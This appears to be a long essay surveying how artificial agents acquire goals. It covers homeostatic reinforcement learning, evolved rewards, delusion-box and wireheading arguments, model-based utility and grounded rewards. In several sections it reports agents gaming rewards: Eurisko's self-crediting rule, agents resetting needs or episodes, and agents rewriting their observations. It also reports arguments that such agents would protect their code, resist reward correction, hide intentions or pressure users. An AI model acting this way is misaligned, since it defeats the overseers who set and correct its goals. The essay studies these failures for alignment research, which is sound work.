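Passing this test isn't enough to give the robot a goal. A car engine passes it too, because it fails without oil, but it does nothing to obtain any. The robot would also have to detect the need and act on it. Di Paolo's contrast with organisms suggests the stricter condition that the system must build and repair the parts it needs to preserve, which ordinary robots don't do.

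However, requiring that nothing outside the system chose its needs would be too strict. Animals did not choose to need food or feel hungry, so this requirement would rule out their hunger as well as a robot's need for charge. A real dependence that the system detects and regulates seems enough to tie a goal to facts about the system instead of a label, although designers still indirectly choose the system's needs by choosing its body.

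Software makes it harder to say what has to survive. If engineers can copy a robot's programs and memories into another body, a flat battery may do little to threaten its survival. The essential variable might then be the condition of the stored copy. If a system rewrites itself, it is also unclear how much can change before it becomes a different system.

### Agents trained on internal balance

Recent experiments show that a reward for internal balance can produce complicated behaviour. Laurençon and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an agent that had to find resources to keep its internal variables near their set points. At first it found resources by exploring. By 14,000 rounds of training, it had learned to walk straight to a resource when the corresponding variable left its set point.

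Other agents have had to learn how to move as well as where to go. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews simulations from 2024 in which agents had to move to reach food, and learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal states. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) found that rewarding the change in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin do, worked better than the other homeostatic rewards tested.

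*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes an agent trained in Crafter, a survival game with many possible activities. The agent's only aim was to keep its body in balance, and it learned to gather food and water, attack enemies and build shelters without separate rewards for these skills. But its body and the game world already made food, water and safety useful for survival, so the agent discovered derived goals.

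*EVAAA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test in a three-dimensional world with obstacles, changing temperatures and a predator. The agents' reward came from four variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. An episode ended if any of these left its viable range. Agents trained with a method that plans using a learned model of the world survived longest, while those trained with two simpler methods could survive only on the easiest level. On unfamiliar tasks, eight human participants succeeded almost every time, far more often than any of the agents, and training on harder levels did not reliably help the agents.

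Some of the agents had also learned to end an episode deliberately when they could not find food, because a new episode gave them a fresh start. Unlike an animal's death, death in the simulation was only a reset, so an agent trained to regulate its body did not necessarily learn to preserve its life.

A summary of related work in AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* cautions that regulating internal states is not evidence of consciousness. Robots already monitor their batteries without any sign that they feel hunger. These experiments also do not show agents choosing their own ultimate goals, since the researchers chose the variables, their set points and the objects that could restore them.

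Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can satisfy its needs without doing anything useful. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it received a reward for finishing. It also had three artificial needs that grew over time: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, defined as the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The total reward from relieving the needs could never exceed this initial drive.

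Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. This was a failure of learning, because finishing the task after one or two resets would have earned at least 1.46 in the layouts tested, while leaving it unfinished could earn at most 0.75. The agents' behaviour remained close to random. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs in the setting tested succeeded.

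The needs in this experiment were the kind of labels Di Paolo objected to. Resetting the numbers removed the needs completely because nothing else in the agent depended on those numbers, whereas a robot that reset its battery gauge would still have an empty battery.

### When the system is already safe

Even a real need gives little guidance once the system has met it. Suppose a robot is on its charging plate with every variable at its set point. It could search for prime numbers, sort a family's photographs or do nothing. If none of these changes its internal state, they all score zero. If moving uses charge, the robot scores best by keeping still.

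The further ahead a robot looks, the more of its choices bear on its survival. It might study the weather, learn to repair its wheels or store spare batteries. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated agents began to plan when resources were sparse, even though they were minimising only internal errors and a penalty for movement. A robot whose ultimate goal is survival can therefore acquire curiosity and control as derived goals. But it would rank them only by how much they protect it, and would have no basis for choosing between two equally safe projects.

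Designers could instead tell the robot to maximise its probability of surviving. It would then rarely run out of things to do, because another spare battery might always reduce the risk a little. It would also have a reason to prefer that battery to helping people, however much it could help them, unless helping made it safer. Keramati and Gutkin's reward avoids this endless accumulation by stopping at the set point, but the robot then has no preference among the things it could do there.

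Designers can combine bodily needs with other goals. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for internal instability from the task reward, so that success at a task may not compensate for serious instability. This works only if the penalty is larger than any reward the task could give. AlphaGalileo's example is a planetary rover that pauses an operation when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level. Survival is a derived goal for this rover, because it has to keep working to complete its mission. When it is safe, it chooses which rock to examine next based on the mission, which people chose.

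## Goals produced by evolution

Keramati and Gutkin attributed an animal's set points to evolution. Natural selection produced creatures with goals without having any goals itself. Some researchers have therefore tried to use an artificial version of natural selection to produce a machine's goals.

This approach uses two processes that run at different speeds. The slower, outer process copies agents with small changes over many generations, and agents with higher fitness leave more copies. The faster, inner process is learning within a single life, driven by a reward that the agent computes for itself. An agent never observes its own fitness. *Learning and evolution* points out that the agent's senses carry only indirect evidence of how well it is doing. Evolution may turn that evidence into a reward signal. For example, if sweet things are food, and one agent inherits a reward for sweetness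 while another inherits a reward for bitterness, the first will learn to eat and its reward will spread.

### Inherited evaluation networks

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated creatures living among plants, carnivores, trees and walls. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move, and learning could change this network. The evaluation network turned the same sensations into a single number for how good the situation was, and it stayed fixed for life. If the number rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and if it fell, less likely.

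If the network gives 0.4 when a plant is three squares away and 0.6 when it is two squares away, the creature will learn to approach plants. A mutant whose network gives higher values farther from plants will learn just as efficiently to avoid them, and will starve. The creatures reproduced if they gathered enough energy and died if they ran out of energy or health, without any formula scoring them.

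In the original runs, populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone did much worse. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) note that the original paper reported no statistical tests and omitted many settings. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

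| Population | Mean steps survived | Trials still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

Adding evolution to learning gained 61 steps, an improvement of about 6% and well outside the margin of error. Evolution alone did worse than random wandering. The 2,000-step limit may explain much of this, because selection needs many generations. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* reports that successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps.

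The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of evolved goals. The best populations inherited their starting action networks as well as their evaluation networks, so better inborn habits may account for some of the 61 steps. Creatures that only learned did nearly as well, although selection had not shaped their evaluation networks. A trial lasts as long as its last survivor, so perhaps a few creatures whose networks happened to favour food were enough to prolong it. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with both processes survived 202 steps longer, a larger gain than learners of either kind got from evolution.

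An evolved goal lasts only while fitness depends on it, as Ackley and Littman's simulation illustrates. Early in a run, the genes that made nearby food seem good hardly varied across the population, while the genes for approaching food varied a lot. Later the pattern reversed. At first, creatures had to learn to approach food, and they could not learn this without the right goal. Once creatures were born approaching food, selection no longer preserved the goal, and mutations accumulated in the genes for it.

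### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto search for the reward function that leads a learner to the highest expected fitness. Their approach keeps the two levels but has no evolving population. Sorg's 2011 thesis on designing rewards for agents with limited abilities, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gave the task its name. The candidate reward functions include one that rewards the agent for fitness itself, so the best candidate can't do worse than that one. It does better when the learner has a limitation that a different reward can make up for.

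An experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

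The bird plans with a model that it learns from experience, but the model assumes that the bird's present observation contains everything relevant. It therefore can't represent the fact that the bird has just checked a corridor and found it empty. The researchers considered rewards of the form

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Before weighting, the second term is 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago. The weights $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$ set how much food and variety matter.

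| Reward | Weight on food | Weight on variety | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms usually ate one and then got stuck. Its model kept predicting another worm at the end of the same corridor, but none could return there until the bird had eaten one somewhere else. With the best reward, which gave variety almost seven times the weight of food, the bird went through all the corridors in turn and ate the worms it came across.

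A short life can have the same effect as a poor model. In another experiment, food appeared in two closed boxes only during the second half of a 20,000-step life. An agent rewarded only for eating learned nothing about the boxes in the first half. The best of the 54,000 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried gave a hungry agent slightly higher reward when a box was half open, so the agent played with the boxes and was ready when the food appeared.

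A learner with unlimited time and a correct model would need no reward other than fitness. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about human desires. In their analysis, a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, but people do better if they want food and sex for their own sake, because nobody understands the world that well.

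This creates a difficulty for a self-programming system, because the best inner reward depends on the learner, which the system keeps changing. Suppose the bird rewrote its model so that it remembered which corridors it had checked. It could then search well without a preference for variety, but it would still be rewarded mostly for doing things it had not done recently. A new search might find a better reward for the improved bird, but it would again need the fitness function. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) tests an algorithm that keeps updating agents' rewards in a simulated ecosystem, on the grounds that fixed rewards can limit an agent's ability to adapt.

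### Van Hateren's internal estimate of fitness

Singh and colleagues' agents pursue whatever reward the search gives them. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, van Hateren (2015) tries to explain how an organism could have an ultimate goal of its own, using a theory with three parts.

The first is true fitness, $f_{\text{true}}$, the rate at which an organism can expect to reproduce. It depends on the organism and its surroundings, and it changes all the time. For instance, it falls when food is scarce and reaches zero at death.

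The second is $f_{\text{est}}$, the organism's internal estimate of that rate. Van Hateren supposes that this estimate is spread over many processes and relies on rough indicators such as hunger or signs of danger, so it need not exist as a number anywhere in the body. Evolution keeps it reasonably accurate, because lineages with bad estimates tend to die out.

The third is random change in the organism's own structure, including its behaviour. The size of the change is roughly proportional to $1/f_{\text{est}}$, so halving the estimate roughly doubles the variation. An organism hardly changes while it is doing well, but when it is doing badly it changes a lot until it happens on something better. The variation then decreases, so the organism stays near the improvement. If the organism can foresee the effect of a change, it can make the change directly without this process.

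Ashby's adaptive system also kept changing its reactions until its essential variables were back within limits. Van Hateren replaces the limits with a graded estimate of reproductive prospects, and relies on the few helpful random changes multiplying through reproduction to outweigh the many harmful ones. Suppose 100 organisms leave an average of half a descendant each per generation. If nothing changes, about 3 remain after five generations. If all of them change at random, and 90 die while 10 find a way of life that yields two descendants each, there will be 320 after five generations. Van Hateren reports that the mechanism works in simulations, both for inherited changes and for changes within a lifetime.

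On this theory, the organism's ultimate goal is a high $f_{\text{est}}$, and all its other goals serve that one. Van Hateren gives two reasons for calling the goal the organism's own. First, the estimate is part of the organism and drives its changes, so no observer has to supply the goal. Second, the estimate refers to true fitness without being rigidly connected to it, so it can be wrong, much as a belief can. A robot that an experimenter breeds for speed has no such goal of its own, because it has no internal estimate of its fitness to drive its changes. By contrast, an organism that happened to be fast could give up speed whenever something else helped it to reproduce.

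The account explains how such a goal arises better than it shows that the goal is really about reproduction. The organism pursues its estimate of fitness, so a change that raises the estimate without raising true fitness satisfies the organism just as well as one that raises both. Selection corrects such errors only across generations, by removing lineages, so an individual may spend its whole life pursuing a mistaken estimate. The theory does not settle whether the estimate is the goal or only imperfect evidence about the goal.

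Van Hateren advises against building machines this way. Machines that reproduced on their own would sometimes multiply like a plague, and would compete with humans and other life for resources. Their overall goal and the smaller goals that served it would be independent of human goals, and therefore probably not aligned with them.

If people tried to remedy this by replacing the fitness estimate with a goal they chose, such as moving quickly, selection would still favour any variant whose inner goal had shifted a little towards reproduction, as long as the machines reproduced on their own. Van Hateren expects the assigned goal to drift until it becomes an estimate of fitness, and to drift faster in more intelligent machines, because intelligence involves constantly revising one's smaller goals. Engineers might isolate the goal from change, though nobody knows whether that would last. People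 could instead control all the copying, as they do with livestock, but van Hateren thinks this would probably be unethical for machines capable of symbolic reasoning, and that the machines would resist it. The argument is strongest for machines that reproduce without permission. If a machine never reproduces, selection cannot push its goal towards reproduction, although the goal could change for other reasons.

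### Learning rules discovered by machine

The outer process can shape more than a reward. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that found the rule by which agents learn. People normally write such rules by hand, like the update for $Q$ in AGINAO, but here the rule was a neural network. It took an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions as input, and produced targets towards which the agent adjusted its behaviour and predictions. The researchers gave some of the predictions no meaning in advance, so the outer process could determine what was useful to predict.

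A population of agents learned by this rule in many games at once. The researchers repeatedly calculated how small changes to the rule would affect the agents' later rewards, and adjusted it to increase them. This is evolution only in a loose sense, because the changes were calculated instead of made by copying the most successful variants. The researchers also restarted the agents from time to time, which favoured rules that helped agents learn quickly within a limited lifetime. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed all existing rules on those games, and did better than several leading methods on games not used to discover it.

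The outer objective was the agents' total reward, with later rewards discounted, averaged over the games. The machine discovered how to learn and, in a sense, what to predict along the way, but people had set the goal. The researchers chose the objective and the games, and the games' programmers had decided long before what would earn points.

Agents can also take over parts of the outer process, as some language-model agents do when they test modified copies of themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse this with a simple model. In each generation, every member of a population takes one of two actions, and the shared environment determines which action succeeds. Those that took it leave $m$ offspring and the rest leave none. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$ and a fraction $f$ of the population takes it, the expected logarithm of the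 population's growth is

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The typical growth rate is highest when $f = p$. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time and $m$ is 2, a population in which 70% take it will typically grow by about 8.6% per generation.

Lo and Zhao then let each individual generate several variants of itself, evaluate them and keep the best. When the evaluation is correct and learning is effective enough, the population adapts faster than it would through natural selection alone or selection combined with inherited learning. But if the evaluator wrongly assumes that the first action succeeds 90% of the time, the population's measured performance improves as it moves towards $f = 0.9$, where it actually shrinks by about 7% per generation. Testing more variants speeds up this move. Selection on actual offspring can eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao warn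 that the correction may be slow.

### What people still choose

The correction in Lo and Zhao's model comes from real births and deaths, which need no evaluator. This suggests that designers could avoid choosing a fitness function by letting agents live, reproduce and die. Elfwing (2007) describes embodied evolution as a method in which a group of robots evaluates, selects and reproduces "without any need for human intervention". Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) contrast most methods for evolving neural networks, which choose parents by their reward and reset the world after each generation, with organisms, which reproduce and die according to their internal condition in a world that they keep changing.

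Removing the explicit score spares designers the hard task of defining intelligence, and they may get goals they would never have thought of. But they still have to decide what counts as reproduction. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version of Ackley and Littman's world, a creature needs 60 units of energy to reproduce and spends 50 on doing so. If reproduction required a visit to a tree instead, selection would favour creatures that liked trees. A robot that reproduces by sending its control program to another robot is subject to the same kind of arbitrary rule, since someone decided when a transfer may take place and whose program survives it.

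The designer makes further choices in setting up the environment. In the rebuilt world each move uses 0.3 units of energy and a plant supplies 100, so one plant fuels about 330 moves and a creature has energy to explore. If a plant supplied 3 units, it would fuel only 10 moves, and selection would probably favour creatures that stayed close to food. The ratio of these two numbers largely determines whether curiosity is an advantage, without anyone specifying whether it is good or bad. Skaba's difficulty therefore returns in another form. Bacteria do very well in nature without general intelligence, so a designer who wants evolution to produce it has to build a world in which generally intelligent creatures leave more descendants than simpler ones.

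Fitness depends just as much on the time scale, because an individual's success can conflict with the survival of its line. In Lo and Zhao's model, with the same numbers, an individual that always takes the first action expects 1.4 offspring, while one that takes it 70% of the time expects only 1.16. Selection over a single generation would favor always taking the first action. But a lineage that does so dies out the first time the second action succeeds, so it has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten generations. Ackley found a similar conflict when he edited the genes of evolved creatures so that they would exploit a couple of resources they had missed. According to *Out of Control*, the edited creatures scored higher as individuals than any before them, but their populations stayed small and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations.

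An implicit fitness standard is harder to examine than a written one. A designer can read a written fitness function and notice that it omits thirst, but has to run a simulated world and see what survives to learn which traits it favors. People would have the least choice over the standard if machines collected their own materials and built their own successors in the open world, and van Hateren advises against building such machines.

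## Goals about the world and goals about a signal

A designer who writes a goal down, instead of leaving it to evolution, still has to decide what the goal refers to. Suppose a robot has to keep a room warm, using a portable heater and readings from a thermometer on the wall. The designer could tell it to bring the reading to 21 degrees, or to bring the air in the room to 21 degrees. If the robot can only switch the heater on and off, both goals lead to the same behaviour. But if it can also carry the heater, it can hold the heater against the thermometer, which will soon show 21 degrees while the room stays cold. A robot with the first goal has good reason to do this, because it takes less energy than heating the room, but a robot with the second goal would gain nothing and would lose its only evidence of the room's temperature.

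Both robots depend on the same thermometer. The first robot's goal is about a signal, the thermometer's reading, while the second's is about a state of affairs, for which the reading is evidence. Most of the goals in earlier sections were about signals, including AGINAO's global reward and the artificial needs in Metoyer's experiment.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They divide an agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where ordinary events happen, and a delusion box, which stands between that environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program $d_t$ to the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

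$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that ignores the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents that, like AIXI, have unlimited computing power. All four have explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if every world without a box pays the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once

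$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box. If honest work earns 0.9, it switches by the time it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. This utility halves in value with each step of delay. Suppose the goal takes 10 steps to reach, but a sequence of 3 false observations would look like success. Actually reaching the goal is worth $2^{-10}$ and using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds 1/128.

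The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It also uses the box, because it can make the box show something perfectly predictable. It can discover that the box exists after fewer mistakes than it would take to learn how a complicated world behaves, so it finds this shortcut first.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, it has the same utility function as the Square agent, so it could still get stuck watching a screen of random images.

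A reward-seeker that uses the box changes only its reward and can still see everything else, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see. Seeing the world matters when the agent has something to lose. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose surroundings can rewrite their program. A reward-seeker that has fixed its reward at 1 can't gain any more, but it can lose everything if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A robot that warms its thermometer and neglects the room may therefore also try to stop people from taking the heater away.

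Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments, not full proofs, and the results concern agents that nobody can build. But a more careful reasoner would still have the problem. They note that even a Gödel machine would use the box. Its proofs concern the reward it will receive, and the box supplies as much reward as possible.

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes a similar shortcut in a much simpler program, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One new rule did nothing except search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating because it appeared to have contributed to everything that went well.

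Lenat dealt with Eurisko's tampering by separating its reward code from the code it could change. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems, but thinks a superintelligent system would break the protection or get someone else to remove it. Protecting the code also doesn't prevent a system from using a delusion box. The warm-room robot can leave its reward function intact and still be rewarded for a false reading.

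### Computing utility from a model

Bill Hibbard's answer, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from how people care about things they cannot currently see. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content about them. This judgement depends on a mental model built partly from past observations. An agent could evaluate its situation the same way, in two steps.

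First, the agent uses its whole history $h$ of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment:

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_{q}\ P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that model $q$ would produce this history, and $\rho(q)$ is the model's prior probability. Hibbard sets the prior to $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the model's length in bits. A model ten bits longer than another is therefore chosen over it only if it gives the history more than 1,024 times the probability.

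Second, the agent computes utility from the states of the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q^{*})\,u_{q^{*}}(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent cannot observe. The agent works out how good each history would be and weights that value by the history's probability.

Suppose a warm room is worth 1 and a cold one 0. If the thermometer shows 21 degrees after the heater has run in the middle of the room for an hour, the robot's model might give a 95% probability that the room is warm, so the utility is 0.95. If the thermometer shows 21 degrees while the robot is holding the heater against it, the heater explains the reading, so the probability that the room is warm might be only 10%, and the utility 0.1. The utility differs even though the reading is the same, because the robot takes its own actions into account.

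One of Hibbard's two examples shows how this removes the incentive to use a delusion box. The environment contains a hidden bit, which we can picture as a lamp in another room. The lamp stays on or off for four steps, then takes a random state for the next four. The agent watches the lamp on a screen, but it also has a control that makes the screen show whatever the agent chooses. At each step the agent guesses the lamp's next state, and a correct guess is worth 1.

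The agent first learns its model during a training period. If it overrides the screen for a step or two and then stops, the screen returns to its earlier state. Something other than the screen must have kept that state, so the model needs a separate variable for the lamp. After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which refers to this variable.

With a true screen, the agent can predict the lamp with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the fourth. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps control of the screen, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. An agent whose guesses had to match the screen instead of the lamp would prefer to control the screen, because it could then set the screen to match every guess.

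| What the guess has to match | Average utility with a true screen | Average utility with a controlled screen |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The model-based agent values a true screen only for the information it provides. It needs to see the lamp once after each random change, and controlling the screen for the other three steps would neither help nor hurt it. Hibbard acknowledges a more general version of this point. In a fully deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its sensors working.

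### Writing a goal for a model that does not exist yet

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer directly to a variable in that model. In Hibbard's method they write a specification, and the agent later searches its model for something that matches. In the lamp example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed". A practical utility function might equal 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification could include his name, address and photographs, and the agent would also have to recognise health.

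Hibbard admits that the method is limited because a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The agent may then fail, or keep learning to try to find a match. Chess doesn't have this problem, because programmers know the environment completely and can write its model themselves. In a completely unknown environment, they have no basis for writing a specification. Hibbard expects the method to work between these extremes, for agents in the physical world, where designers can safely assume that there will be people, buildings and so on. Hibbard supports this with two small examples but offers no proof for agents in general.

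The agent also needs a reasonably accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers that inaccurate models cause simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

But a specification can pick out the wrong thing even in an accurate model. Suppose the designer gives the robot a thousand past readings and tells it to control whatever quantity they recorded. The readings fit the temperature of the room, but they fit the temperature of the thermometer even better. Both temperatures are real, so a good model contains both. If the robot chooses the thermometer's temperature as its target, it will compute its utility from an accurate model and still hold the heater against the wall. Model-based utility stops an agent from mistaking a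 false observation for success, but the designer still has to specify which feature of the world the agent should control.

### When a better model has no place for the goal

Even a specification that matches correctly may stop matching when the agent learns more. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the things and states in an agent's model of the world its ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal defined in the old one may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

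This problem is especially serious for a self-programming system because it may build and replace its own concepts for as long as it runs. A goal about a signal would avoid the problem, since a reward of 1 is still a reward of 1 whatever the agent believes about atoms. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. A designer who uses a signal to protect the goal from changes in the agent's beliefs therefore exposes it to the delusion box.

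De Blanc's own solution translates the goal. The agent builds a map $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with a probability for each. The value of a new state $s$ is the average value of the old states $s'$ to which it corresponds:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find a good map, the agent also builds an approximate inverse $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. It then adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. For each action $x$, this means

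$$T^{x}_{\text{new}} \approx \phi^{-1}\, T^{x}_{\text{old}}\, \phi$$

where $T^{x}$ is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another after that action. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent's sensors will show.

De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five squares. The table gives the best map that de Blanc's program found, with values rounded. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

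| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the map gives the natural answer, and the agent walks to the new right end. The method can fail for the other goal, which is to stand on the third square. That square used to be one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, square 4 is one step from the right end and square 3 is two steps from the left end, and the map favors square 4. If the designer chose the third square because a window is two steps from the left end, the agent will now stand in the wrong place. This happens because the map compares only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the designer's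 reason for choosing the square.

The map also gives every new state some value, even if the old goal depended on a mistake and nothing in the new model should take its place. De Blanc's program improved its maps by small steps and got stuck at different solutions on different runs, so the published map is the best of ten. The method applies only to models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and hopes that others will find better solutions, perhaps by studying how people reinterpret their own values when their beliefs change.

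### Rewards from measured events

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a less demanding way to connect goals to the world. They would keep rewards but base them on measured consequences of an agent's actions, and they call such rewards grounded. Today's language models often learn instead from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an answer without seeing its effects. For example, an expert can prejudge a cake recipe by reading it, while a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted. They argue that prejudgement limits an agent to strategies people already appreciate, and that grounded rewards would let it discover better ones.

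They list many measurements that could serve as rewards, including exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and the strength of a material. They also cite an argument that maximising even one such signal might be enough to produce general intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. If so, nobody would have to solve Skaba's problem of defining general intelligence in a fitness function. Designers would still have to choose a signal and a world in which simple behaviour fails, as with evolution.

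Silver and Sutton accept that an agent devoted to one signal would not serve the varied goals of its users. They therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with its user and surroundings as input and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user then reports being exhausted, it might give more weight to sleep and less to steps. The agent learns to maximise this reward, while a slower process adjusts how the measurements are combined to improve the user's feedback. This resembles the optimal reward problem, with user satisfaction in place of the fitness function.

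The main safety advantage they claim is that people can correct a bad reward as its effects appear. If an agent whose goal was making paperclips began to cause concern, the network could change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and say it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI could improve itself.

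The rewards in "The Era of Experience" are grounded only in the sense that they measure something outside the agent, and a measurement is still a signal. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, makes this a central objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He points out that an agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for hours of sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not solve the problem, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

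Byrnes also considers the slower process that adjusts the reward, and supposes that it can choose any combination of 100 measurements. If every combination would lead a powerful agent maximising it to do something terrible, it doesn't matter how cleverly the process chooses. Byrnes calls this set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes's examples support this claim but don't prove it for every combination, and they assume a very capable agent. An assistant that can only send messages cannot reach the step tracker, so encouraging the user to walk may be its best option. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for present systems. When a simulated racing boat learned to collect points by circling instead of finishing the course, its developers could have changed the reward and trained it again. But Byrnes argues that an agent that is good at planning will foresee such a correction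 and treat it as an obstacle to its current goal, and that it may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example instead assumes that people will notice the problem and still be able to change the reward.

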